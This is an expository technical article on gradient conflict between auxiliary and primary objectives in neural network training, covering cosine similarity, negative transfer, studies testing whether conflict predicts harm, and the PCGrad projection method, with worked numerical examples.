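# Gradient conflict between auxiliary and primary objectives as a model of subgoal competition

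## What are primary and auxiliary objectives, and when do their gradients conflict?

Engineers often train a neural network on several objectives at once. The primary objective measures the result they care about, and an auxiliary objective is added only to improve performance on the primary one. It often does, but sometimes the network ends up worse at its main job than it would have been without it. AI safety researchers know a more general form of this problem, in which a part meant to serve a larger goal pulls the whole system away from it. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of the research institute MIRI, for example, warned against a house-building system containing a part whose only goal is to build stairs. With auxiliary objectives, one can calculate this pull.

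### Losses, heads and shared parameters

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training needs a loss, a single number that falls as the network's outputs get better. The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to every parameter, and so gives the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the loss fastest. A training step moves the other way:

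new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

Here η, the step size, is a small positive number. Each step normally uses a small random batch of the data, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data.

Two objectives can affect each other only through parameters that both of them update. In the usual design, which Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, use in their experiments, one large shared network turns the input into an internal representation. A small head for each objective then turns that representation into an output. The auxiliary loss never touches the primary head. It updates its own head and the shared parameters, and any help or harm to the primary objective travels through the latter. Training minimizes a weighted sum:

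L_total = L_primary + λ L_aux

The loss weight λ sets how much the auxiliary loss counts. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues point out in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) that engineers usually hold λ constant, although an auxiliary objective may help early in training and hurt later.

Large language models now routinely use this recipe. Their primary objective is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In multi-token prediction, extra heads also predict tokens further ahead, and the average of their losses, weighted by λ, is added to the main loss. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained this way. In the original DeepSeek-V3 design, as *LightMTP* (2026) describes it, the extra modules are dropped after training, so they affect the final model only through their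 influence on the shared network. Other developers keep the extra heads to draft text that the main head then checks, which speeds the model up. The auxiliary objective then has some value of its own, and the line between primary and auxiliary is less clear than the definitions suggest.

A single auxiliary gradient can also have both a helpful and a harmful part. Teoh showed that the gradient of a look-ahead head splits exactly into two parts. One moves the head's prediction toward the one the model itself makes for the same token when it reaches that position. The other comes from the difference between the model's prediction and the actual token. This second part had a low signal-to-noise ratio, and it interfered more with next-token learning as the models grew. When Teoh kept it out of the shared network, next-token prediction improved at every size from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

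*Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes auxiliary learning as a special case of multi-task learning in which one task matters and the others support it. In ordinary multi-task learning, every task matters. For example, a network for street scenes may have to label each pixel and estimate its distance, and its designers want both answers to be good. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) give an auxiliary example in which a recommendation system has few records of purchases but many of clicks, so its designers add click prediction to improve purchase prediction. The mathematics of the two cases is nearly the same, but failure means something different in each. The designers of the street-scene network might accept slightly worse distance estimates for much better labels, but those of the recommendation system should not accept worse purchase predictions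 for better click predictions, because they added click prediction only to improve purchase prediction.

### What a step on one loss does to the other

Write g_primary and g_aux for the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared parameters θ. Suppose that training takes one step on the auxiliary loss alone, so that θ changes by −η g_aux. For a small change, the primary loss moves by its slope times the change, summed over all parameters:

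change in L_primary = −η (g_primary · g_aux) + terms of order η²

The dot stands for the inner product, which is the sum, over all parameters, of the product of the two slopes. The auxiliary step lowers the primary loss if this sum is positive and raises it if the sum is negative. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write out this relation for a robot model in *MorphAct*, and *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) reaches the same quantity from how fast a loss measured in one place changes with the size of a step taken for another.

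Gradient conflict means this inner product is negative. The definition is symmetrical, since a primary step then also raises the auxiliary loss. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) used the same sign to compare pairs of training examples, calling a positive product "transfer" and a negative one "interference". They noted that both depend on shared weights. Giving each objective its own parameters therefore removes both.

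The size of an inner product depends on how long the two gradients are, so researchers usually report the cosine similarity:

cos = (g_primary · g_aux) / (length of g_primary × length of g_aux)

The cosine similarity between two gradients runs from 1, when they point the same way, through 0, when a small step on one loss leaves the other unchanged, to −1, when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the gradients' lengths discards their relative size, which also matters. Mueller and colleagues distinguish conflict of direction from conflict of magnitude, in which one gradient is so much longer than the other that it dominates the update. "Conflict" alone nearly always refers to direction.

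Conflict does not mean that the primary loss goes up. Training takes the two steps together, and the combined step changes the primary loss by about

−η (|g_primary|² + λ g_primary · g_aux)

The first term always lowers the primary loss. The second raises it when the gradients conflict, but it outweighs the first only if the component of the weighted auxiliary gradient that opposes the primary gradient is longer than the primary gradient itself. If it is shorter, the primary loss still falls, but more slowly than it would without the auxiliary objective. This holds for small steps of plain gradient descent. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the step separately for each parameter, which can change the direction of the update and therefore whether it raises or lowers the primary loss.

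### An example with one parameter

Du and colleagues illustrate the point using a "network" with a single parameter θ. The primary loss, (θ − 10)², is lowest at θ = 10, and the auxiliary loss, θ², is lowest at θ = 0. Their gradients are 2(θ − 10) and 2θ.

At θ = −20, the primary gradient is −60 and the auxiliary gradient is −40, so both steps increase θ and the cosine is 1. An auxiliary step of size 0.01 moves θ to −19.6 and lowers the primary loss from 900 to 876.16. The first-order formula predicts a fall of 0.01 × 2,400 = 24, and the actual fall is 23.84. At θ = 5, the primary gradient is −10 and the auxiliary gradient is 10, so the cosine is −1. An auxiliary step of the same size moves θ to 4.9, away from 10, and raises the primary loss from 25 to 26.01. The product of the gradients is 4θ(θ − 10), so the two losses conflict when θ is between 0 and 10 and agree outside that interval. Because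 conflict depends on the current value of the parameter, Du and colleagues, who built a training rule on the cosine, caution that it is a local quantity and can't safely be used to predict how a whole training run will go.

The weighted sum (θ − 10)² + λθ² has its minimum where 2(θ − 10) + 2λθ = 0, that is, at

θ = 10 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, training settles at θ = 5 and leaves a primary loss of 25. With λ = 0.1, it settles at about θ = 9.09 and leaves a primary loss of about 0.83. Training on the primary loss alone would reduce it to zero, but training with any positive λ does not.

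But the auxiliary loss helps at first. If both runs start at θ = −20 with a step size of 0.01, then after 20 steps, training on the primary loss alone reduces it from 900 to about 401, while training on the weighted sum with λ = 1 reduces it to about 258, because both gradients push θ to the right and the combined steps are longer. A comparison at step 20 would therefore favor the auxiliary objective. The two runs reach the same primary loss after about 80 steps. After 200, the primary loss is 0.28 in the run trained on it alone and stuck at 25 in the run trained on the weighted sum.

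In this example, the gradients also start to conflict before the auxiliary objective does any harm. They conflict once θ passes 0, but with λ = 1 the combined step keeps lowering the primary loss until θ reaches 5. The harm is that θ stops there, short of the primary minimum.

### Conflict where training comes to rest

The stopping point deserves a closer look, because it affects how to read any measurement of conflict late in training. A weighted sum comes to rest where its total gradient is zero:

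g_primary + λ g_aux = 0, so g_primary = −λ g_aux

This holds only if both gradients are zero, so that the parameters suit both losses, or if the gradients are exactly opposed, with a cosine of −1. In the example with λ = 1, they are −10 and 10. In their survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) call a point Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the gradients is zero there. For two losses, *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) writes the condition as αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂ = 0, with α between 0 and 1, which is the equation above divided by 1 + λ.

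Ending a run in perfect conflict therefore does not necessarily mean that optimization failed. The run may have reached exactly the compromise that the engineers specified when they picked λ. The conflict is then a result of that compromise, and any objection would be to the choice of λ or of the auxiliary loss.

Real networks never show a clean −1, since researchers measure gradients on small batches. Wu and Hong (2026), in *AcrossVAM2.0*, adapted a video generator with five billion parameters. Their primary loss was the one that trains the generator to produce video, and their auxiliary loss rewarded it for tracking how points on a surface move from frame to frame. Over the last 100 of 1,000 steps, the gradients conflicted in 41%, 58% and 53% of updates in three separate runs, while the average cosine stayed between −0.004 and 0.002. Wu and Hong conclude that conflict is frequent and that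 averages hide it. That is fair as far as it goes, but a rate near one half with an average near zero is also what two unrelated noisy directions would produce in a space of millions of dimensions. The numbers cannot separate a standing trade-off from sampling noise. (Their runs also altered the auxiliary gradient whenever it conflicted, so the resting point of a plain weighted sum applies to them only loosely.)

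Liu and colleagues provide a baseline for gradient conflict. They took a trained robot model of about 3.4 billion parameters and computed its gradients on 65 kitchen tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on a tap. None of these tasks is auxiliary to another, but conflict is calculated the same way. Gradients from two different tasks conflicted about 48% of the time. Gradients from two batches of the same task conflicted 39% of the time in the part of the model that handles vision and language and 43% in the part that produces movements. Most of the conflict measured between tasks would therefore occur even if the tasks were identical. Only the gap of five to nine percentage points suggests competing demands.

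Liu and colleagues also applied 260 updates and measured how each one changed the loss. Every update lowered the loss on the batch that produced it, by 2.4% on average, and raised the loss on between 22 and 46 of the other 64 tasks. Across all the updates, however, rises and falls in the loss on other tasks were almost equally common (8,310 and 8,326), and the largest rise was 0.8%. On fresh data from the update's own task, the loss rose in 133 of the 260 cases, so at this checkpoint a single step on a small batch did not reliably help even the task it came from.

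A cosine near zero can hide cancellation between layers as well as noise. The inner product is a sum over every layer of the network, so positive contributions from some layers can cancel negative ones from others. About a third of the total contribution canceled in this way between different tasks, compared with less than a quarter within a task. Two objectives may therefore compete quite strongly in one layer even when the cosine for the whole network makes them look unrelated.

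### Transfer gain and negative transfer

Everything so far concerns single steps and training losses. The designers want to know something else: is the finished network better at the primary task for having had the auxiliary objective? Jiang and colleagues define the transfer gain as a plain difference:

transfer gain = primary performance with the auxiliary objective − primary performance without it

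Performance here means a score where higher is better, such as accuracy on images the network did not see in training. A gain below zero is called negative transfer. Measuring the gain takes at least two training runs, one with the auxiliary objective and one without. These runs use a lot of compute for a large model, which partly explains the interest in gradients as a warning sign that requires less.

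Jiang and colleagues distinguish weak from strong negative transfer by how the gain depends on λ. Negative transfer is weak if the gain is negative at the current λ but some other positive λ would avoid the harm, and strong if the gain is negative at every positive λ. They found both kinds in one collection of images that covers several styles. With paintings as the primary task and all the other styles as auxiliary tasks, the gain was positive at low λ and turned negative as λ rose. With quick line sketches as the primary task, the gain was negative throughout. A designer can fix weak negative transfer by choosing a better λ. No constant λ fixes strong negative transfer, so the designer must either drop the auxiliary objective or find another way to use it.

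"Strong" describes how persistent the harm is, not how large. In the one-parameter example, the weighted sum leaves a primary loss of 100λ²/(1 + λ)² once training has settled. This loss is above zero for every positive λ, so the example counts as strong negative transfer if one scores the training loss itself. But at λ = 0.01 the loss is about 0.01, which no experiment on a real network would detect. The classification also depends on the length of training, as the 20-step run showed.

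Weak negative transfer can occur even when the two losses have the same minimum and there is no trade-off to strike. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, studied a network that learns two tasks from noisy labels, with a setup in which one and the same set of parameters is ideal for both. Because the labels are noisy and the step size stays fixed, the parameters never quite settle. They jitter around the ideal point, and the jitter causes a small lasting error. For a linear network and small steps, the primary error relative to training without the auxiliary task is

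1 − ρ² λ(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

where ρ is the correlation between the output weights of the two tasks. If ρ is 0 the auxiliary task makes no difference at any weight. Otherwise it helps for λ between 0 and 1, does nothing at exactly 1, and hurts above that. The best weight is √2 − 1, about 0.41, however closely related the tasks are. For identical tasks (ρ = 1, with separate noise on each set of labels) this weight cuts the error by 17%, while λ = 2 raises it by two thirds. The second set of labels averages out some of the noise in the first, but adding its loss also makes every step longer, and longer steps mean more jitter. Past λ = 1 the jitter wins. In this model a helper with exactly the right destination still does harm, simply because its weight is too high.

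## Does gradient conflict predict harm to the primary task?

Engineers often blame negative transfer on gradient conflict. They reason that conflict slows the fall of the primary training loss, and that a network that trains less well also performs worse on new data. Arithmetic shows that conflict slows training when steps are small, but slower training need not give a worse network, because a network can reach a low training loss by memorizing its examples and then fail on new ones. Most of the groups that tested the full explanation found that it fails at the link between training loss and performance on new data.

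### Slower training without worse results

To test whether gradient conflict predicts harm, Jiang and colleagues used the image collection where they had found weak and strong negative transfer. They trained a small image-recognition network, ResNet-18, for 25,000 steps on the primary task alone, which was recognizing either paintings or quick line sketches. They then took one more step on the primary and auxiliary losses combined and measured the transfer gain, which is how much better the network did on held-out images than after a step on the primary loss alone. They repeated this for many batches and for loss weights between 1/16 and 1. The cosine similarity of the two gradients was only weakly related to the transfer gain, and the harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely.

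They got a similar result when they replaced the auxiliary images with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters. Weight decay pulls every parameter toward zero, so it conflicts with the primary loss whenever larger parameters would reduce that loss. Engineers use weight decay anyway, because it discourages memorization. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a conflicting auxiliary task can help in the same way, by raising the training loss and lowering the error on new data.

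The formula for a single step makes clear how this can happen. Write g_new for the gradient of the primary loss on new data. Adding the auxiliary gradient to a step changes that loss by about

−ηλ (g_new · g_aux)

Researchers usually measure conflict using g_primary, computed on a training batch, instead of g_new. Once the network fits its training examples closely, these two gradients can point in quite different directions, so the auxiliary gradient may oppose g_primary and still agree with g_new.

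However, taking one step from a trained network is a narrow test because it leaves out the thousands of earlier steps in which an auxiliary task shapes what the shared network represents.

Jiang and colleagues found that the gap between training and test data matched harm more closely than gradient conflict did. Raising λ is roughly like mixing more auxiliary images into the training set, which can bring the mixture closer to the test images or further from them. They measured this gap as one minus the average probability that the trained network assigned to its top answer on the primary test images. With paintings as the primary task, the gap first shrank and then grew as λ rose, matching the gain's turn from positive to negative. With sketches, where the gain was never positive, the gap grew throughout.

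The comparison with the cosine is not quite fair, since the gap was measured on networks trained in full at each λ, while the cosine had to predict the effect of one step. Confidence on the test images is also closely related to accuracy on them. The measurement needs a finished network, so it can explain harm after training but not predict it earlier.

Mueller and colleagues followed whole training runs. They split a collection of small clothing pictures into two halves of 25,000 and made the first half the primary task. The auxiliary task used the second half, with its labels either correct or shuffled so that the model could only memorize them. The correctly labeled half improved test accuracy on the primary task, and the shuffled half reduced it.

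They then compared the networks at moments when their primary training losses were equal. Accuracy on test images still differed, which would not happen if conflict did its damage by leaving the training loss too high. The difference was already visible when the training loss was more than a thousand times its final value, and it lasted for the rest of the run. In four other collections of image and text tasks, the tasks that gained or lost most from joint training showed the same early difference. Joint training did generally end at a higher training loss than separate training, but this slowdown could not account for the harm, and it also occurred when joint training helped.

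Mueller and colleagues varied the amount of conflict by training three primary tasks from CIFAR-100, each with randomly chosen sets of the other tasks. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, which divide into 20 tasks of five classes each, such as telling kinds of fish apart. Solutions trained with more conflict tended to be sharper, meaning that a small change in the parameters raises the loss steeply, and to have other properties that researchers associate with poor performance on new data. But conflict had almost no relation to test accuracy. For the fish task, the auxiliary set with the lowest gradient similarity gave the best accuracy.

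A weakness of their conflict measure is that it depends partly on the number of tasks. They took the cosine between the primary gradient and the sum of all the tasks' gradients, including the primary one. If K gradients have equal length and are all at right angles to each other, this cosine is 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for twenty. Adding tasks also adds training images, and the benefit of the extra data could have masked some harm from conflict.

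An earlier experiment on language tasks gives a reason to distrust gradient agreement too. In *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022) trained the language model T5 on several tasks at once, normally with a short label in front of each input to identify the task. Without the labels, the gradients conflicted slightly less toward the end of training, but the results were worse. Accuracy at deciding whether one sentence implies another was 51%, about chance, compared with 68% with the labels. The gradients may have conflicted less because the network could no longer tell the tasks apart.

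### Does it matter whether the tasks share examples?

Zhang and Cheng (2026) report in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* that gradient similarity predicts the benefit of joint training, at least for molecules. They used 12 toxicity tests on a shared set of 7,831 compounds. For each of the 66 pairs of tests, they trained a separate network on each test and a joint network on both. They measured the benefit as the joint network's AUC minus the average AUC of the two separate networks. AUC is the probability that a network ranks a random toxic compound above a random harmless one.

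The correlation between cosine similarity and benefit was 0.71. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, and pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%.

Zhang and Cheng argue that earlier studies failed because their tasks did not share examples. Unless two tasks label the same molecules, differences between their gradients reflect differences between the molecules as well as between the tasks. Zhang and Cheng tested this by removing shared compounds step by step and checking how well gradient similarity matched the correlation between the tasks' labels. The match fell from 0.79 at full overlap to 0.53 at 40% overlap, 0.25 at 30% and 0.15 at 10%. The midpoint of the drop on a fitted curve is at 29.7% overlap.

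This could reconcile the results, since Jiang and colleagues' paintings and sketches are different images from their auxiliary ones, and the CIFAR-100 tasks share no photographs. A large study of drug data is also consistent with this explanation. In *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2026) trained one network to predict whether compounds act on 244 protein targets, with well over 90% of the measurements missing. Joint training improved the AUC for 137 targets, so transfer did occur. They estimated it by adding data for one target at a time and recording how predictions for the others changed. Rank correlations between these estimates and a gradient-based score ranged from about 0 to 0.26, and grouping the targets by that score brought no reliable improvement.

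But the 30% threshold is not a threshold for predicting benefit, because Zhang and Cheng measured the correlation of 0.71 only at full overlap and did not test whether it falls as overlap shrinks. The match with label correlations did fall. Zhang and Cheng also calculated those correlations from the shared compounds, so they become less reliable when fewer compounds are shared, and Zhang and Cheng attribute about half of the decline to this. In a separate set of 21 enzymes with an average overlap of about 20%, the match was still 0.67, which they attribute to the pairs with above-average overlap.

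The CelebA collection of face photographs offers a better check because every image is labeled for all the attributes, such as glasses or gray hair. In *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026) scored pairs of tasks by the inner product of one task's gradient with the other's update, divided by the loss and averaged over training. For nine CelebA attributes, the score correlated at 0.32 with the measured gains from joint training, compared with 0.16 for an older method that takes trial steps. On three other collections, their score reached between 0.36 and 0.47. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in gains, whereas 0.71 accounts for half. The comparison is loose because their score is not a plain cosine, but it shows that having every label on every image does not guarantee a good prediction.

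Even where gradient similarity predicted the effect of joint training, conflict in the strict sense, meaning a negative cosine, added little to the prediction. In Zhang and Cheng's toxicity data, 97% of task pairs had positive cosines, so most of the pairs harmed by joint training had gradients that agreed slightly. The strength of the agreement was the useful signal. Their benefit score also averages over both tasks, so a pair can score well when the auxiliary task gains a lot and the primary task loses a little.

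### Harm when the gradients are at right angles

*Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (Kang, 2025) reports negative transfer with no measurable average gradient conflict. Kang trained a network to predict electrical resistivity, hardness and whether an alloy forms a glass. The data contained 52,388 measurements of resistivity but 800 of hardness and 840 of glass formation, mostly on different alloys.

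In Kang's results, a gradient cosine near zero accompanied both clear harm and almost none. Sharing a network instead of using separate ones lowered R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions account for, from 0.83 to 0.72 for hardness and from 0.90 to 0.84 for resistivity. The cosine between the hardness and resistivity gradients averaged −0.0002 over training, with a spread of 0.028. Glass formation had equally orthogonal gradients, but its accuracy fell only from 81% to 79.5%, a difference within the spread between runs.

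Kang's main explanation is the imbalance in the data, which a further experiment tested by discarding resistivity measurements:

| Resistivity measurements | R² for hardness |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.830 |
| 5,000 | 0.866 |
| 10,000 | 0.845 |
| 25,000 | 0.756 |
| 52,388 | 0.668 |

With up to 10,000 resistivity measurements, the shared network predicted hardness about as well as a separate one or slightly better. It did worse only as the imbalance grew beyond that point.

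The batch size may explain how this happens. Kang trained on batches of 32 examples. If these were drawn at random from the pooled data, about six in ten batches contained no hardness measurements. To compensate, Kang multiplied the hardness loss by 65 in the main comparison, so hardness affected the shared network through rare but very large steps, which Kang thinks destabilized it. The cosine between two gradients doesn't measure this effect, because it ignores both the gradients' lengths and how often each task appears.

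Kang also proposes that resistivity and hardness depend on an alloy's composition through different formulas, which pull the shared network in directions 66 to 75 degrees apart. This proposal has weaker support. The angles come from idealized formulas rather than the network's gradients, and an angle below 90 degrees means agreement. Kang's data are also evidence against it. When Kang trained the shared layers on resistivity alone, froze them and added a hardness head, R² was 0.860, compared with 0.868 for a network trained on hardness from scratch, so the layers trained for resistivity evidently suited hardness well enough.

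One result fits the imbalance explanation less well. In a version with milder loss weights, Kang used projection to remove the part of each gradient that pointed against another, and the R² for hardness rose from 0.76 to 0.86. Kang takes this as proof that conflict was harmful. But if the cosines at individual steps were only a few hundredths, projection had very little to remove. Either some steps conflicted strongly and canceled out in the average, or projection helped for another reason, and we can't tell which from Kang's averages.

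### What the cosine fails to measure

Some of these weak correlations may come from poor measurement. A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate, and noise pulls the cosine toward zero. If the noise in the two gradients is independent,

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × r₁ × r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the cosines between each estimated gradient and its noise-free version. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) provides a figure for a model trained on 100 tasks with images and text. Gradients from 200 examples had an average cosine of 0.847 with gradients from 1,000. If the larger sample counts as noise-free, a true cosine of 0.5 between two tasks would come out at about 0.36. Jiang and colleagues used batches of 48, which are noisier still. In their experiment, a real link between conflict and harm could have looked weaker than it was.

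Mueller and colleagues averaged the cosines from 200 batches, which makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't remove the shrinkage. Removing it requires averaging the gradients before taking the cosine.

When the two tasks share examples, the noise in their gradients is no longer independent. The same molecule or photograph contributes to both gradients, so their inner product also depends on how its two labels relate. This may partly explain why Zhang and Cheng saw a clearer signal at full overlap.

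The number of parameters also affects how to interpret a cosine. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/√d, or 0.001 for a million parameters, so a cosine of 0.03 can be a real signal if measured precisely enough. *Architecture-driven Shift* (2026) makes this argument layer by layer. It splits the cosine into a part that reflects the tasks and a noise part that shrinks as the layer gets wider, and concludes that any sizable conflict in a wide layer is genuine. However, the split is an assumption, and the relevant number is the layer's effective dimension, which can be far below its parameter count because gradients tend to vary along relatively few directions.

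The result also depends on which parameters one includes. Contributions from different layers can cancel, as they did in the robot model, and the 2022 experiments by Mueller and colleagues compared architectures using only the half of the network that processes the input. The cosine for two tasks can also change with the network, so it isn't a fixed property of the tasks. Zhang and Cheng compared which toxicity tests had similar gradients in different networks. The results had correlations of 0.71 to 0.81 among three networks that learned their own representation of a molecule, but only 0.38 to 0.46 between those three and a network that received a fixed list of chemical features.

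The cosine also describes only one moment in training. *TRINITY* (2026) presents a model for detecting video highlights, trained on three losses. The cosines between the gradients of those losses were negative early in training and then settled near zero. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) examines a much simpler case, a network of adjustable resistors that learns one task and then another. When the second task required the opposite outputs for the same inputs, the gradients pointed in opposite directions and the network lost the most performance on the first task. When the tasks were identical, the gradients agreed and it lost nothing. Conflict therefore corresponded to harm at these two extremes. In between, the cosine varied more between checkpoints, partly because one of the gradients could be close to zero, and the direction of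 a very short gradient is unstable.

Gradient cosines are hard to use as an early warning of harm. In the experiments at equal training loss, joint training affected test accuracy early, when cosines are often least stable. Zhang and Cheng averaged their cosines over the last fifth of training. Their similarity scores after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.63 with the final scores, which rose to 0.73 after 20 passes and 0.89 after 50.

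*Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026) tests whether gradient conflict early in training predicts worse final performance in models that learn both to interpret and to generate images. The main experiment covers 63 training runs, with seven ways of combining the gradients, three data mixtures and three random seeds. The rank correlation between conflict at step 200 and the final joint score at step 900 was −0.198, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.463 to 0.079. More conflict went with slightly worse scores, but the data are also compatible with no relationship. No measure of gradient direction had both a correlation of at least 0.3 in magnitude and a confidence interval that excluded zero.

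The interval is still consistent with a moderate correlation. If some of the seven methods neutralize conflict, pooling them would also hide some of its effect. But a correlation of −0.2 would be very little help to a designer deciding at step 200 which of these runs to stop.

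## What does projecting away conflicting gradients achieve?

Gradient conflict is a poor predictor of harm, but removing it might still help in the cases where it matters. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known method for removing it, PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients"), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. They designed it for networks whose tasks all matter. When one objective is primary and the other auxiliary, treating them equally has a downside that is easy to calculate.

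### When conflict is supposed to matter

Yu and colleagues hypothesized that conflict between gradients does damage when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the losses have high curvature, meaning that their slopes change quickly along the step. They did not consider conflict harmful by itself, since adding the gradients still gives a correct direction for lowering the sum of the losses. But when one gradient is much longer, it dominates the step. Because the loss surface bends upward, the task with the longer gradient then improves less, and the other task worsens more, than their initial slopes would indicate.

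They illustrated this with two losses, each shaped like a deep, curved valley and dependent on only two parameters. The optimizer Adam reached the bottom of one valley and stalled there, at a point where all three conditions held.

### The projection

PCGrad removes the conflict. At each training step it computes the gradient of every loss with respect to the shared parameters. For each task's gradient g_i, it then goes through the other tasks in random order. When g_i has a negative inner product with another task's gradient g_j, PCGrad replaces g_i with

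g_i − (g_i · g_j / |g_j|²) g_j

When the inner product of two tasks' gradients, g_i and g_j, is negative, PCGrad subtracts the part of g_i that points against g_j, which leaves a vector at right angles to g_j. Otherwise, g_i stays as it is. PCGrad always projects against the other tasks' original gradients. It then adds up the resulting gradients and passes their sum to the optimizer in place of the sum of the originals.

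The order of the projections can matter only when there are more than two tasks. Each projection then changes the vector that the next one starts from, so a fixed order could consistently favor some tasks. On a set of 50 robot tasks, Yu and colleagues got clearly better results with a random order than with a fixed one.

### What peace costs the primary objective

Suppose the primary gradient is (1, 0) and the auxiliary gradient is (−2, 1). Their inner product is −2 and their cosine is −0.89. The plain sum is (−1, 1), and its inner product with the primary gradient is −1, so a small gradient descent step using the sum raises the primary loss.

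PCGrad turns the primary gradient into (1, 0) + (2/5)(−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4), and the auxiliary gradient into (−2, 1) + 2(1, 0) = (0, 1). Their sum, (0.2, 1.4), has an inner product of 0.2 with the original primary gradient and 1 with the original auxiliary gradient, so a small step now lowers both losses.

These inner products are first-order gains, meaning the fall in each loss per unit of step size. Training on the primary loss alone would have given a primary gain of 1. Projection therefore removes four fifths of the primary gain so that the auxiliary loss does not rise. It removes the same share of the auxiliary gain, which falls from 5 to 1. In general, projection leaves each of two conflicting objectives with 1 − cos² of the gain it would have had alone. This follows from a result that Menon, Tezaur and Jagtap (2026) prove in *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free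 Gradients*.

That is a reasonable bargain between two tasks that both matter. But an auxiliary loss has no value in itself, so there is no good reason to hold the primary objective back just to keep the auxiliary loss from rising for a step. (Projecting only the auxiliary gradient would leave the primary gain at 1.)

Lowering the auxiliary loss weight λ doesn't restore the lost primary progress under PCGrad either. With λ = 0.01, the weighted auxiliary gradient is (−0.02, 0.01), and the weighted sum is (0.98, 0.01), with a primary gain of 0.98. PCGrad still projects the primary gradient against the auxiliary direction, which λ does not change, so the projected primary gradient is again (0.2, 0.4) and the primary gain is still 0.2. In this example, PCGrad yields a larger primary gain than the weighted sum only when λ is above 0.4.

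With two objectives, PCGrad's step is itself a weighted sum. Yu and colleagues show that it equals

(1 − cos · |g₂|/|g₁|) g₁ + (1 − cos · |g₁|/|g₂|) g₂

In the example, the factors are 3 for the primary gradient and 1.4 for the auxiliary one, so the update has the same direction as it would with a λ of about 0.47. If the two gradients have the same length, the factors are equal, and PCGrad takes a longer step in the direction of their plain sum. In effect, PCGrad sets a new λ whenever the gradients conflict.

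### What the theorems guarantee

Yu and colleagues proved two main theorems about PCGrad with two tasks. The convergence theorem assumes that both losses are convex, or bowl-shaped, and that the step size is at most 1/L, where L is an upper limit on the curvature of the total loss. Under these conditions, training approaches either the lowest possible total loss or a point where the two tasks' gradients point in exactly opposite directions (a cosine of −1). At such a point, each projection removes the whole gradient, so training stops.

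The earlier one-parameter example shows how bad this stopping point can be, because with a single parameter the gradients can only point in the same direction or in opposite directions. With λ = 1, the weighted sum left a primary loss of 25. With the same start and step size, PCGrad takes the same steps until θ first passes 0, at step 40. The gradients then conflict, so both projected gradients are zero and θ stays at 0.12, where the primary loss is about 98.

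Yu and colleagues answer that noise from small batches makes a cosine of exactly −1 unlikely in practice. They also saw no sign of slow convergence in their learning curves. Even so, PCGrad changes where training can stop. Without noise, it can stop wherever the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, whatever their lengths, whereas a weighted sum can stop only at a compromise determined by λ.

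The other theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves a lower total loss than one step along the plain sum. The gradients must conflict strongly enough for their difference in length:

cos ≤ −2|g₁||g₂| / (|g₁|² + |g₂|²)

If the gradients have equal lengths, only a cosine of −1 satisfies this. If one is ten times longer than the other, −0.2 is enough. The curvature along the plain step, ℓ, must also be at least ξL, where

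ξ = (1 − cos²) |g₁ − g₂|² / |g₁ + g₂|²

Lastly, the step size must be at least 2/(ℓ − ξL). These conditions match the hypothesis about conflict, unequal gradient lengths and curvature, but they also require a large step.

The theorem is less useful than it seems because it requires a large step. The step size must be at least 2/ℓ, and since ℓ cannot exceed L, that is at least 2/L, twice the largest step that the convergence theorem allows. By the bound used in the proof, a step that large along the plain sum does not lower the total loss. The theorem therefore compares PCGrad with a step that has already overshot, and a smaller step size might also have fixed that. For very small steps, the plain sum lowers the total loss fastest for its length, so PCGrad can do better only by taking a longer step. The (1, 0) and (−2, 1) example never meets the theorem's conditions, because its ξ is exactly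 1. In that example, a small step lowers the total loss by 2 per unit of step size along the plain sum and by 1.2 with PCGrad.

Yu and colleagues also looked for their three conditions in a real network, which they trained to make a simulated robot arm reach for a spot and press a button. In the first 100 iterations, curvature was positive and rising. Conflicting gradients usually also met the condition on length, until the network trained with PCGrad began to learn the second task. This timing fits the hypothesis, but Yu and colleagues tested only one pair of tasks. They also checked the curvature condition only by testing whether ξ was at most 1, which is necessary but not sufficient for the condition to hold.

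### The results in 2020

PCGrad's strongest results came from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a reward. On Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, a single network trained in the ordinary way failed to learn half of the tasks, even with a separate head for each. With PCGrad, a single network learned all ten tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the 50 in the larger. Separate networks for each task learned as many, but needed about 2 million more samples for the smaller set and 15 million more for the larger.

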